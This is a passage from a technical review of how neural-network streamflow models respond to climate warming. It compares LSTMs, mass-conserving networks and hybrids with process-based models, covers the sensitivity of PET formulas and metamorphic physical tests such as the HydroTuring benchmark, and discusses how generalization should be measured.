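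Another option is to build more of the process into the network. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Physics-Encoded GeoAI to Improve the Physical Realism*, developed a "physics-encoded" network for runoff under climate change. They argue that ordinary networks respond unrealistically mainly because these networks depend on data and lack process understanding. The MC-LSTM results support the second explanation, because that network conserved water but did not learn how evaporation responds to PET.

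### Responses that the limit did not correct

In the main test, Wi and Steinschneider changed only the daily weather. The networks also receive fixed attributes of each catchment, including its average temperature, average PET, aridity (the ratio of PET to precipitation) and share of precipitation that falls as snow. When they updated these attributes to match the warmer climate, all three Great Lakes networks predicted more water at some sites, from 15% to 40% of them depending on the network and PET formula. The LSTM did this most often.

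Even the MC-LSTM-PET made this mistake. Its limit prevents losses above PET but does not require losses to rise when PET rises. For example, PET could increase from 650 to 725 mm a year while the updated attributes cause the gates to reduce the loss from 600 to 550 mm. Runoff would then increase by 50 mm, even though the model conserves water and stays within the limit.

The likely cause is the small range of climates in the training set. Each catchment has only one value for each attribute, so a network can learn an attribute's effect only by comparing places, and 141 catchments in one region provide few comparisons. The national LSTM's predictions stayed stable when its attributes changed. Li and colleagues tested a different LSTM with HydroTuring and found that updating the attributes strengthened a response to warming that was otherwise too weak in three of five repeats. Leaving the attributes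 fixed can therefore hide part of a network's climate response, but changing them can push the network outside its training range.

The networks and process-based models also differed on the timing of flow. Warming should bring more winter rain and earlier snowmelt, so half of the year's flow should pass the gauge by an earlier date. In the process-based models, this date came up to 60 days earlier, depending on the catchment. The median shift in the Great Lakes networks was about a week smaller, and their shifts varied much less between catchments. These networks also predicted smaller declines in the highest 2% of flows.

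Shijie Jiang, another reviewer of Wi and Steinschneider's preprint, suggested that the networks rely on the seasonal pattern of temperature and PET. Adding 4 °C to every day does not change that pattern, whereas a process-based model melts snow whenever the air is warm enough. The PET limit does not help, because it restricts evaporation and has no effect on when snow melts.

The national LSTM came closer to the process-based models on both timing and high flows. More varied training data may explain this, but Tarasova pointed out that the national LSTM also had different weather inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

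With Priestley–Taylor PET, the process-based models gave conflicting predictions for the lowest 30% of flows. HBV and HYMOD mostly predicted increases, while the Sacramento model predicted a decline similar to the networks' 15% to 25%. The comparison can't show which of these responses is right.

Daniel Klotz, one of the hydrologists who introduced the LSTM to streamflow prediction, objected more broadly in his review that no catchment will ever be exactly 4 °C warmer every day while sunlight, wind and rain stay the same. His group had avoided such tests because it expected ordinary networks to fail when the relationships between inputs change. He still supported publication and was impressed that a network with only a few extra assumptions did well.

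His objection limits what we can conclude from the LSTM's 20% loss, but artificial weather is unlikely to explain the whole error. The LSTM that Bohl and colleagues tested also exaggerated the decline in flow, even though its inputs came from real warm years.

### The case for a continental LSTM

Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about unconstrained networks. In *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, they argue that an LSTM trained across a continent is better suited to climate studies than process-based models calibrated on single catchments. They tested the models on 148 snowy catchments in northeastern North America.

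They trained one LSTM on these catchments and another, the continental LSTM, on the same catchments plus 1,000 more, many of them further south. Average temperatures range from 0.5 to 11.1 °C in the original catchments and from 9.1 to 21.8 °C in the added ones. If a northern catchment warmed by 6 °C, its new temperature would therefore already be common in the continental LSTM's training data, whereas a process-based model calibrated on that catchment would have to extrapolate.

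The larger training set improved accuracy in the present climate. Over five withheld years, the continental LSTM had a median NSE of 0.76, compared with just above 0.71 for the regional LSTM and 0.63 for the best of four process-based models. Martel and colleagues then tested the models with 3 and 6 °C of warming and with 20% more or less precipitation.

The response to precipitation was measured as elasticity, the percentage change in flow divided by the percentage change in precipitation. With 20% more precipitation, the continental LSTM's median flow rose by 31.1%, an elasticity of about 1.55. The results were compared with published estimates from measured records, which include 20 catchments in the study area.

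| Model or estimate | Median elasticity | Catchments with elasticity below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 1.77 | 7% |
| HMETS | 1.72 | 16% |
| HSAMI | 1.65 | 23% |
| Regional LSTM | 1.51 | 48% |
| Continental LSTM | 1.55 | 37% |
| Published estimates | – | 75% |

The first three rows show process-based models. Both LSTMs came closer to the published estimates than these did, although all the models seem to respond too strongly. The comparison is useful because it relies on measurements, but it covers only 20 catchments, and estimates of elasticity vary with the method.

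A closed water budget does little to determine how streamflow responds to rainfall. If a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation and 400 mm reaches the river, 20% more precipitation adds 200 mm. If all of that reaches the river, streamflow rises by 50%, an elasticity of 2.5. If all of it evaporates, the elasticity is 0. Both outcomes conserve mass, as does everything between them. An unconstrained network with enough data did better on this response than three models with explicit water budgets.

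The evidence on temperature is weaker. With 3 or 6 °C of warming, the continental LSTM's mean flow changed less than that of the process-based models, while the regional LSTM's changed more. But the process-based models calculate PET from temperature and season, without measured sunlight. By Wi and Steinschneider's reasoning, such formulas exaggerate water loss, so an LSTM could predict a smaller loss than these models and still overestimate it. In the Great Lakes test, the LSTM also looked reasonable when compared with process-based models that used Hamon PET.

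Martel and colleagues next used end-of-century projections from 22 climate models under very high emissions. These projections change temperature and precipitation together, so they are more realistic than a uniform 4 °C warming. The LSTMs and process-based models predicted similar changes in annual flow, but the LSTMs predicted much larger declines in autumn. The LSTMs' predictions also differed more between the three hottest and three coldest projections than the process-based models' predictions did. The continental LSTM's lower sensitivity to temperature therefore did not hold in every test.

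Their most direct evidence comes from analogue catchments. For each northern catchment and climate projection, they chose the ten of the additional 1,000 catchments whose area and present climate best matched its area and projected climate. They then compared each model's future flow through the year with the average measured flow of those ten. The continental LSTM matched best, followed by the regional LSTM, by small but statistically significant margins.

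This test favours the continental LSTM because its training data included the analogue catchments. The regional LSTM was not trained on them and still beat the process-based models, so this advantage can't explain the whole result. A more serious problem is that Martel and colleagues matched the catchments on temperature, precipitation and area, but not on sunlight. If the analogues are warmer partly because they are sunnier, as in Wi and Steinschneider's pairs, their flow is lower than greenhouse warming alone would make it. A network that attributes the whole difference to temperature would then match the analogues well but predict too large a loss of flow under greenhouse warming.

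The continental LSTM can't separate the two effects, because its only weather inputs are minimum and maximum temperature, rain and snow. Martel and colleagues expect more input variables to make such networks more robust to climate change. However, the national LSTM's inputs included sunlight, an obvious variable to add, and it still predicted a 25% loss.

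## Batteries of physical tests for trained models

Sensitivity tests often judge a network by comparing it with process-based models, which can disagree with each other. In behavioural testing, the tester instead specifies in advance how physics requires a run with altered input to differ from an unaltered control run. For example, if the tester adds 120 mm of rain on one day, runoff must match the control run before that day and be no lower than the control run after it.

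Software engineers developed this method, which they call metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* that a model can fail a test without being wrong, because the rule may not apply to the case or the pass mark may be stricter than the measurement allows. They tested networks that simulate flowing fluids. One rule requires equal volumes to flow into and out of every small region. It holds for their flow around a cylinder, but they rejected it for fast air around a wing because the density of that air changes.

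### One degree warmer in 12 basins

In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) raised precipitation by 10% in 12 American basins and, in a separate test, warmed every day by 1 °C. They compared an LSTM trained on 671 basins with two process-based models, HBV and GR4neige, which they calibrated on each basin separately. Four of the 12 basins were warm and at low elevation, four were at very high elevation, and four were in between. Every model had an NSE above 0.8 in all 12 basins during the calibration years, so a poor fit to those years could not explain a strange response.

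More precipitation should increase flow. Warming should reduce flow in the low basins, because more water evaporates. In the high basins, warming should first increase flow, because more precipitation falls as rain and snow melts earlier, and then reduce flow once the snow has gone.

All three models responded to extra precipitation as expected. They also responded to warming in the expected direction in the high and intermediate basins, although the LSTM's changes were generally smaller and smoother than those of the process-based models. The test can't show which models' changes were the right size. In the low basins, the process-based models almost always predicted less flow after warming, but the LSTM often predicted more, especially during floods.

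Disagreement with the two process-based models didn't prove the LSTM wrong, because both models share the assumptions behind the expected response. Reichert and colleagues therefore retrained the LSTM in several ways. It still predicted that warming would increase flow when they gave it fewer catchment attributes, and when they trained it only on the 515 basins below 1,000 m. When they used only the 211 basins below 300 m, warming mostly reduced flow, as expected. All these versions fitted the measured flows very well. The increase was probably an error that the LSTM had learned, because a river's real response can't depend on which other rivers are in the training set.

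Training on the high basins as well did not make the LSTM less accurate in the low ones, but it made the model's response to warming worse, which complicates the case for training on as many catchments as possible. Wi and Steinschneider found that a national LSTM usually predicted the right direction of change, but they examined annual runoff across hundreds of catchments, while Reichert and colleagues examined daily flow in four low basins.

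*Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* found the same error in a much larger sample of 672 North American catchments where LSTMs predicted streamflow well. In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a brief rise in temperature increased the predicted flow, even without rain. In snowy regions, the LSTMs responded to higher potential evapotranspiration as if it melted snow, apparently using it as a substitute for temperature.

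### How HydroTuring checks its own tests

Neither study included a mass-conserving network, but HydroTuring, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, includes one. It has 37 tests, of which 24 concern the conservation of mass, seven energy and six momentum. Eighteen of the 37 tests compare two or more runs of the same case. The table shows some of the mass tests.

| Change to the inputs | Requirement |
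|---|---|
| Air 3 °C warmer, same precipitation | Runoff falls by at least a tenth of the rise in evaporative demand |
| Rain in place of snow | Runoff changes by no more than 5% of the precipitation |
| An extra 120 mm storm | Runoff is no lower on any later day |
| A 60 mm storm on a wetter catchment | At least 1.2 mm more runs off |
| The largest storm made up to ten times larger | Between 10% and 105% of the added rain runs off |
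| The same weather in hourly instead of daily steps | Runoff volumes agree within 10% |

Paired runs can reveal faults that a single run would not show. A model that doesn't use temperature, for instance, can close its water budget perfectly, but it fails the warming test because its runoff doesn't change.

HydroTuring generates new weather for every test from a recorded random seed, so a model can't have memorized the cases. Most tests use one invented catchment of 250 km², with soil that can hold 320 mm of water. Each test uses at least three sets of weather, and a model passes only if it meets every requirement in all of them.

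Li and colleagues check the tests themselves with 77 reference models, of which 18 obey the relevant physics exactly and 59 contain a deliberate fault. They accept a test only if the exact models assigned to it pass and the faulty ones fail for the intended reason. One faulty model averages runoff over seven days centred on the current day, so the river rises before the rain falls. Another sets its storage to whatever value balances the budget, so the budget always closes but the storage goes outside the physical range.

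A third broken model never produces more than 25 mm of runoff a day, much like an LSTM with a low limit on its output. It passed the extreme-rain test in four of ten sets of weather, so a test with one set could easily have missed the fault. A test with three of the ten sets would miss it in only 4 of the 120 possible combinations.

### What 32 models passed and failed

Li and colleagues ran HydroTuring on three of the exact reference models, 22 process-based models and seven AI-based models. The exact models passed every test they could be scored on. The process-based models passed 302 of 398 scored tests (76%), and the AI-based models passed 98 of 133 (74%).

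These averages are poor summaries of either group. Among the process-based models with at least 20 scored tests, the best passed 21 of 22 and the worst 7 of 22. Five of the seven AI-based models are versions of one mass-conserving network, and they account for 101 of the 133 scored tests, so the 74% mostly reflects that network's results.

Li and colleagues could not score 49% of the 1,184 combinations of model and test, usually because the model did not output a quantity that the test needed. For example, a network that predicts only streamflow can't be scored on a water-budget test, which also needs evaporation and storage. Over 80% of the combinations with energy and momentum tests were unscored, so the results mainly concern mass.

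No model failed the basic requirement that its water budget close over the whole record. The largest imbalance among the 22 models with a reported value in the main budget test was 2.5% of precipitation. Some models failed in other ways. One process-based model stored 363 mm of water in soil that can hold 320 mm, and another evaporated 1.27 times the PET. A third closed its long-term budget to within 2.5% but failed to balance 133 of 1,316 individual rain events.

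More models failed the irrigation test than any other. It withdraws 380 mm of water over ten years, and in 20 of the 27 scored models the withdrawal did not change the water budget. Many of those 20 probably cannot represent withdrawals, so a count of failed tests can include both missing features and wrong responses.

### Five versions of one mass-conserving network

Wang and Gupta (2023), in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, designed a network unit that works as a single water store. If X(t) is the water in the store and U(t) is the day's precipitation, then

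X(t+1) = (1 − o(t) − l(t)) × X(t) + U(t)

Here o(t) is the fraction of stored water that flows to the river, and l(t) is the fraction lost, mainly to evapotranspiration. The rest stays in the store. With 100 mm in the store, o = 0.05 and l = 0.03, the river gets 5 mm, 3 mm is lost and 92 mm remains. The three fractions always add to 1, so water conservation is a hard constraint. Training determines how the fractions depend on the stored water and the weather. Modellers can connect several of these units to represent a catchment.

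Li and colleagues tested five checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved after different numbers of passes through the training data. All five closed their water budgets to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each failed other tests.

| Passes through the training data | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 of 20 | 5 |
| 27 | 18 of 20 | 2 |
| 619 | 17 of 21 | 4 |
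| 2,707 | 14 of 20 | 6 |
| 2,999 | 14 of 20 | 6 |

The checkpoints have the same architecture and hard constraint, so their differences must come from the trained weights. These differences are unusually clear evidence that conservation does not determine a network's other responses. More training did not steadily reduce the number of failed tests either, since the checkpoint after 27 passes failed the fewest.

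The checkpoint after 2,707 passes had some of the strangest responses. Doubling the largest storm increased runoff by 117 mm for every extra 100 mm of rain. The water budget can still balance if the other 17 mm comes from storage or from water that would otherwise have evaporated. After three years of constant weather, when flow should have settled to within 1%, this checkpoint's runoff still varied by 11.7%.

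Four of the five checkpoints failed the test that applies a 60 mm storm to a wetter catchment. Three of these produced only 0.1 to 0.4 mm more runoff than on the drier catchment, and the fourth, saved after 2,707 training passes, produced 2.3 mm less.

Wang and Gupta's equations allow this kind of mistake. In their simplest version, the fraction that flows to the river is

o = κ ÷ (1 + exp(−a − bX))

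where κ, a and b are fitted numbers. They expect the fraction to stay the same or rise as the store fills, but training can make b negative, and the fraction then falls. Suppose it is 0.10 when the store holds 100 mm and 0.06 when it holds 150 mm. The fuller store then releases 9 mm instead of 10 mm, and the water budget closes in both cases. Li and colleagues did not trace the failures to a cause, so this is only one possible explanation.

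Modellers usually choose among trained versions by their streamflow scores, as Wang and Gupta did. Li and colleagues suggest also running physical tests on saved checkpoints and considering the results. But once a developer has used a test to choose a model, passing that test is weaker evidence that the model will respond correctly in other cases. For this reason, HydroTuring lets evaluators add private tests.

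### A streamflow LSTM and a hybrid

The LSTM in HydroTuring uses public weights from the family of models behind Google's flood forecasts. It outputs only streamflow, so Li and colleagues could score it on just 11 tests, and it passed five. When the largest storm was increased to ten times its original size, the LSTM predicted that only 35 mm (7%) of the 526 mm of added rain would run off. A simple exact model sends 56% to 100% of the added rain to the river, and the invented catchment's soil can't absorb 526 mm. This failure resembles the flow ceiling that Baste and colleagues found.

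During two years without rain, the LSTM's flow stayed close to 0.3 mm a day instead of declining. The LSTM also failed the test with hourly weather, by an amount equal to 73.8% of precipitation, because it treats each hourly rainfall rate as a daily total. That failure shows the network shouldn't be used with hourly data, but is only weak evidence of how well the network represents a catchment.

The LSTM produced 16.4 mm more runoff from the 60 mm storm when the catchment was wetter, so it passed the test that four of the five mass-conserving checkpoints failed. An unconstrained network can therefore learn a physical response that a mass-conserving network gets wrong.

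The hybrid in HydroTuring is a differentiable HBV model, so a neural network can be trained through the HBV equations. It passed the three closure tests it was scored on and the extreme-rain and warming tests, but failed six others. When precipitation fell as rain instead of snow, the hybrid's runoff dropped by 34.8% of the precipitation, compared with 8.4% for the LSTM. Both exceeded the 5% limit. In another test, the hybrid produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain. Li and colleagues do not say where the extra water came from.

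### Substitute inputs and pass marks

Some of these failures may come from the test conditions. The LSTM needs inputs that HydroTuring doesn't supply, such as net radiation and air pressure, so Li and colleagues estimated them from the generated weather. They took the catchment attributes from the first year of that weather or set them to the training average. The results therefore apply to an LSTM running on substitute inputs for an average catchment rather than to Google's working forecast system.

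These choices can change a result. In an early run of the hybrid, using a different but reasonable value for a missing seasonality attribute changed the outcome of two tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a model has broken a physical law or is just far outside its training range. They plan to add tests that use the attributes of real catchments.

Results also depend on the pass marks, some more than others. Any limit on the water-budget imbalance between 2.6% and 15% would give the same results, because every evaluated model is below that range and the deliberately leaky one is at 15%. The LSTM was much closer to the pass mark in the warming test. In the example Li and colleagues report, its runoff fell by 0.088 mm for each millimetre of added evaporative demand, short of the required 0.10 mm, while the exact model's runoff fell by 0.20 mm.

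The warming test sets a minimum response but no maximum, so a network that loses far too much water as the air warms could pass it. The LSTM in Wi and Steinschneider's experiment with two PET formulas is one such network.

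## What each kind of test can and cannot show about extrapolation

Nobody can yet check a prediction against measurements from a world 4 °C warmer. Researchers therefore have to test predictions against some other reference, and the choice of reference limits what a pass or a failure can show.

| Test | Source of the correct answer | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
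| Sensitivity test | Physical reasoning or other models | The response breaks a rule, if the rule applies to the case | Whether the response has the right size |
| Simulated warmer climate | The simulation | The network did not learn the simulation's response | Whether the simulation is right |
| Withheld floods | River gauges | The model predicts larger floods badly in today's climate | The response to warming |
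| Warmer decades | River gauges | The model was less accurate, or predicted the wrong change, in warmer years | The response to stronger warming |

### Possible responses and accurate ones

A sensitivity test can prove a model wrong when the model's response breaks a physical rule. In California, for example, an LSTM predicted that warming would increase runoff in catchments with almost no glacier ice to melt. The same prediction could be right in a catchment with a large glacier, so the proof holds only where the rule applies.

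Passing a physical test is weaker evidence than failing one, because most physical rules allow many responses. In the +4 °C experiment around the Great Lakes, the unconstrained LSTM predicted that mean flow would fall by 20%. Wi and Steinschneider call the implied water loss unrealistically large, but it is not impossible. In the earlier example of two closed budgets, the model whose runoff fell by 20% still kept its yearly loss below PET. To show that the LSTM is wrong, we need evidence about how large the loss should be.

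The MC-LSTM-PET's results show that a plausible response may not be accurate. Its response was similar to that of the process-based models with both PET formulas, but for the same warming in the same catchments, it predicted a much larger loss with Hamon PET than with Priestley–Taylor PET. At most one of these predictions can be accurate. The test showed that the network uses PET to determine its losses, but not that the losses are right.

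### Process-based models as the standard

Wi and Steinschneider judged the size of each response against three process-based models. That standard favours the MC-LSTM-PET, because all four models receive the same PET and use it to limit evaporation. They may all be wrong in the same way, for example if unmeasured groundwater leaves a catchment. The close agreement of the three process-based models on mean flow is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

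Wi and Steinschneider's comparison was fair in one respect, because it used the models' responses in the catchments and years they were trained on, so no model was tested in an unfamiliar place.

The process-based models split two to one on whether low flows would rise or fall, and the majority could be wrong. In her review of Wi and Steinschneider's preprint, Larisa Tarasova noted that the process-based models sometimes differed more from each other than from the networks, and questioned whether they were a reliable baseline. She also asked for an estimate of the uncertainty in their parameters.

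The final paper compares ten calibrations of each process-based model. The results for mean flow held across calibrations, but the changes in low flow differed widely. Recalibration tests only a model's parameters, so any errors in its equations would remain in all ten versions. Percentages also exaggerate the disagreement because low flows are so small. A 20% decline from 0.20 mm a day, for example, is only 0.04 mm a day.

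Measurements can provide a more independent standard. Martel and colleagues compared responses to rainfall with estimates from river records, and Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of catchments with different temperatures. But neither method isolates the effect of warming, because warmer places also differ in sunlight, soil and vegetation.

### Whether energy-based PET is right

Wi and Steinschneider chose Hamon and Priestley–Taylor because the two formulas are near opposite ends of the range of temperature sensitivity. Milly (2015) compared six common formulas in *Potential Evapotranspiration as a Source of Uncertainty and Bias* and found that their sensitivity to temperature varied almost tenfold, with temperature-based formulas the most sensitive.

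The right answer could still lie outside the range. Milly and Dunne (2017), in *A hydrologic drying bias in water-resource impact analyses of anthropogenic climate change*, tested PET methods in regions and seasons where plants have plenty of water. Actual evapotranspiration should then be close to its potential rate, so a good method should reproduce the increase that climate models simulate. Seven common methods all tended to overestimate the increase substantially. The exception was a simple rule that makes PET proportional to the available energy:

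PET = k × R

Here k is a constant and R is the depth of water that the net radiation could evaporate. In a hydrologic model, the other methods produced errors in runoff about as large as the runoff changes that the climate models simulated.

The Priestley–Taylor formula multiplies R by a fraction that grows with temperature, so its PET always rises more with warming than it would under the energy-only rule. In the Great Lakes experiment, net radiation generally rose by less than 5%. If the energy-only rule is right, PET should also have risen by less than 5%, so even the process-based models lost too much water. The LSTM's 20% loss would then be further from the truth than it appeared in the original comparison.

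However, Milly and Dunne took climate models as their standard, and those models may misrepresent how plants respond to CO₂. Plants take in CO₂ through small pores called stomata, which also release water vapour. When the air contains more CO₂, the pores open less and each leaf loses less water. Lemaitre-Basset, Oudin and Thirel (2022), in *Evapotranspiration in hydrological models under rising CO2*, point out that PET formulas often neglect this effect. They added it to the widely used Penman–Monteith formula in three ways and examined the effect on future runoff in France. *Hydrologic implications of vegetation response to elevated CO2 in climate projections* (2018) also modified that formula, and the change reconciled drought indices with the runoff that climate models project.

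How much water plants will save is uncertain. More CO₂ also promotes leaf growth, and a larger leaf area can release more water. In *How stomatal function shapes evapotranspiration in a rising CO2 world*, Liu, Swann and Kooperman (2026) found that uncertainty about leaf pores affects evapotranspiration more than this extra growth does on about 32% of land, mostly in wet areas. Plants that release less vapour also change the air around them, which can increase evaporation again. A team led by Yuan Xing found that such atmospheric feedbacks substantially limit these water savings, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

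Loss of snow has the opposite effect. Snow reflects much of the incoming sunlight, so when it melts earlier, the ground absorbs more energy and more water evaporates. Milly and Dunne (2020), in *Colorado River flow dwindles as warming-driven loss of reflective snow energizes evaporation*, estimated that the river loses 9.3% of its flow per degree of warming. Wi and Steinschneider assume that the surface reflects 23% of sunlight with or without snow, so their Priestley–Taylor PET may rise too little in snowy catchments, even if it rises too much elsewhere.

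### What the comparison of two PET inputs still shows

Wi and Steinschneider's main argument rests on the difference between two PET inputs, so Priestley–Taylor PET doesn't have to be exactly right. They follow Lofgren and Rouhana, who suggested using this difference to test whether projections are physically plausible. The LSTM predicted almost the same water loss with both inputs, so it evidently had not learned how PET affects that loss.

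That alone doesn't prove the LSTM's loss wrong. The network also received temperature, sunlight, humidity, air pressure and wind, and could in principle have estimated evaporation from these without using PET. If it had predicted a 7% loss with both formulas, it would have been just as insensitive to PET but possibly correct. The argument therefore still depends on the assumption that a loss close to the Hamon result is too large. Most of the evidence on PET supports that assumption, but the effect of snow on absorbed sunlight makes it less certain in cold regions.

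A model that responds to PET has a practical advantage even if today's PET formulas are wrong. Hydrologists can give the MC-LSTM-PET a better estimate that accounts for plants and snow, and its predicted water losses should change accordingly. An LSTM that has learned to rely on temperature instead would probably benefit much less.

### Changing one input or all of them

Adding 4 °C to every day while keeping humidity, sunlight and rain fixed creates weather that may never occur. For example, warming air from 15 °C to 19 °C without adding water vapour lowers its relative humidity from 70% to about 54%. In a warmer climate, evaporation would normally add vapour to the air, so such a large drop every day is unrealistic.

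The dry air could explain part of the LSTM's large loss. Dry air increases evaporation, an effect the Priestley–Taylor formula barely includes, so the LSTM's response may have been reasonable for unrealistic weather. Dry air is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the national LSTM still predicted a loss of about 25% when Wi and Steinschneider raised the vapour pressure along with temperature.

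Shijie Jiang, another reviewer, objected to using the term "climate change" for an experiment that broke the normal relation between temperature and humidity and left out the effects of CO₂ on land. Wi and Steinschneider added "a sensitivity analysis" to the paper's title. They also softened their conclusion, from saying that physical considerations "are necessary" for realistic projections to saying that they "may be necessary".

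Changing one input at a time is still the best way to find out which cause a model has learned, because errors can cancel in a realistic combination of changes. Suppose warming should reduce runoff by 30 mm and extra rain should increase it by 50 mm, for a net gain of 20 mm. A model that predicts −60 mm and +80 mm gets the same total, but it would predict twice the correct loss in a climate that became warmer but not wetter.

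Changing all the inputs together tests whether the model predicts the right total for a climate that could occur. Wi and Steinschneider recommend climate-model output for this test because its temperature, humidity, radiation and rain are physically related. They warn that correcting each variable separately for bias, a common step in impact studies, can disturb these relationships.

A compromise is to change closely linked physical variables together and others separately. A researcher could raise temperature and humidity together while keeping sunlight fixed, then change sunlight on its own. This would show whether a network's predictions mix up the effects of warmth and sunlight, without making the air unrealistically dry.

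### Simulated answers and measured ones

In a simulated climate, researchers know the correct answer exactly and can separately vary causes that always change together in nature, as Clark and colleagues did with CO₂ and ocean temperature. A network that fails in simulation probably can't be trusted in the real atmosphere, where the data are noisier. Success shows only that the network reproduces the simulator's physics, including any mistakes about clouds or plants.

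Simulations can also make conservation look more useful than it is in practice. A well-built simulator has a closed water budget, so its data fit the constraint. Records from real rivers often don't balance, so a constraint that improves predictions in a simulation may make them worse on real data.

Tests on warmer decades include such imbalances, but the warming is small. A reviewer asked Bohl and colleagues to alter their models' inputs as well. In their published response, *Overview of changes in the revised manuscript* (2026), they argued that their test would already reveal strong sensitivity to temperature. They also pointed out that Martel and colleagues had imposed warming of 3 and 6 °C, far more than the rivers had experienced. That difference is also a reason to do both tests, because an error that is hard to detect after 1.4 °C of warming could be large after 4 °C.

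Temperature changed much more than precipitation or PET between Bohl and colleagues' two periods, but that alone doesn't show that warming caused the loss of accuracy. They trained a separate statistical model to predict which catchments would lose the most accuracy. For all three hydrological models, the best predictor was a catchment's average flow per unit of area, and the amount of warming contributed less. Snowy catchments at high elevation often have high flow per unit of area, so snow may explain part of this pattern.

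Data that look like measurements can come from a model. Bohl and colleagues acknowledge that no direct measurements of snow exist for whole catchments, so they compared their models' snow estimates with other simulations, some of which incorporate measured snow depths.

A robustness assessment test also uses observed data, to check whether a model's errors depend on the climate. If a model overestimates flow by 2% in cool years and underestimates it by 6% in warm ones, its bias depends on temperature or on something that changes with it. Bohl and colleagues suggest this as a further test of networks and hybrids.

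### What it means to generalize

Bohl and colleagues define generalization only by the change in accuracy between climates, so a model that is equally poor in both counts as generalizing perfectly. For example, a model that predicts each period's average flow every day has an NSE of 0 in both a cool and a warm climate.

This problem affected how Bohl and colleagues worded their results. An anonymous reviewer of their preprint objected to the statement that HBV "generalizes equally well", because HBV was clearly less accurate than the other models. Bohl and colleagues changed the text to describe a similar reduction in accuracy.

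Sacha Ruzzante raised a broader question in a public comment on the preprint. He asked whether a model generalizes best if it has the smallest error in the warm period, the smallest loss of accuracy, or the best prediction of the change in flow. Climate studies usually report percentage changes, so he considered the predicted change most relevant to them. His invented example gives peak flows in cubic metres per second:

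| | Cold period | Warm period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Model with a constant bias | 90 | 135 | +50% |
| Model with a shrinking bias | 90 | 148 | +64% |

The model with the shrinking bias is more accurate than the other model in the warm period, but it exaggerates the change, which the other model predicts exactly. Ruzzante argued that Bohl and colleagues' definition would favour the wrong model.

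Bohl and colleagues disagreed, replying that a model's accuracy should start out good and stay stable, so they too would choose the model with the constant bias. In their view, a large improvement is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the model's accuracy depends on temperature or some other outside influence. This answers Ruzzante's example only if we measure errors in percent. In cubic metres per second, their chosen model's error grows from 10 to 15, so its accuracy isn't stable either.

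They also argued, correctly, that predicting the right change isn't enough, because a model can do so for the wrong reasons. This is a good reason to examine accuracy as well. They added that a model with good, stable accuracy will probably predict the change correctly, but that holds only if its errors are small compared with the change. For example, if flow really falls by 4.6% and a model's bias moves from +1% to −3%, the predicted fall is about 8.4%, almost double the real one, even though neither bias looks serious.

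Bohl and colleagues added a comparison of predicted and observed changes to the final paper, which made the study much more informative. The LSTM had the highest NSE but exaggerated the fall in average flow. The hybrid predicted drought volumes better than the LSTM did. However, Ruzzante noted that the hybrid predicted them more accurately in 2000–2023 than in the cold period, while the LSTM's error hardly changed, so the LSTM may have predicted the change in drought volume better. Ruzzante added that comparing each catchment separately would show this more reliably than comparing medians.

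NSE can also change when a model's errors don't, because it depends on the variance of the observed flow. With a squared error of 1, NSE is 0.80 if the variance is 5 and 0.75 if it is 4. With a squared error of 2, the same change in variance lowers NSE from 0.60 to 0.50. A period with less variable flow can therefore look like a failure to generalize, especially for less accurate models, so researchers should also report errors in millimetres.

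Bohl and colleagues cite a study that trained a conventional model to keep its errors constant over time, which improved generalization in some circumstances but reduced accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the model will be used, since a flood forecaster needs small errors now and a reservoir planner needs accurate predictions of change over several decades.

### Other differences between the models

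A good score can't show that a constraint helped if the models being compared also differ in other ways. For instance, the two sea-ice emulators predict different quantities, and an MC-LSTM differs from an LSTM in more than conservation.

A model may also contain a constraint that has little effect. In a hybrid, a network can change the process parameters every day and so override much of what the equations do. Suppose a store should release 5% of its water each day. If the network can set that share anywhere between 1% and 50%, it largely controls the flow, even though water is still conserved. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, developed a way to detect when a hybrid effectively bypasses its constraints. They warn that it is risky to call such a model interpretable without checking what happens inside it.

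Researchers can avoid confusing such effects by changing one thing at a time, as Clark and colleagues did with their energy constraint. No comparable experiment covers all the constraints used in streamflow models.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the architecture, inputs, outputs and number of stores the same in every version. The MC-LSTM is a natural choice because a modeller can loosen its water balance without replacing the rest of the network. Each version in the table keeps the constraints of the versions above it.

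| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Open stores | Nothing: fitted factors can create or remove water |
| Closed budget | Water in equals water out plus the change in storage |
| PET limit | Daily losses cannot exceed PET |
| Direction rule | Losses cannot fall when PET rises and everything else stays the same |
| Process equations | Explicit rules for snowmelt, soil water and groundwater |

One more version should have an uninformative constraint, such as a limit based on randomly shuffled daily PET values. If this constraint improves predictions as much as the real PET limit, the benefit comes from restricting the network rather than from the physics.

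The correct answers should come from at least two simulators with different equations. Neither should share the equations of the last version in the table, because that would give that version an unfair advantage. Researchers would train every network on today's climate only, then test it in several others: warmer with the same sunlight, warmer with more sunlight, wetter, drier, and with and without a plant response to CO₂. They should then repeat the whole experiment with part of the recorded snowfall removed, since real gauges miss some snow, to see whether a closed budget still helps when the data don't balance.

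Each version also needs many training runs from different random starting weights. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, and two versions differ by δ on average, the number of runs per version needed for that difference to equal two standard errors is

n = 8σ² ÷ δ²

For a standard deviation of 0.02 and a difference of 0.01, that means 32 runs of each version. Averaging the runs into one prediction, as many streamflow studies do, improves accuracy but hides the variation between them.

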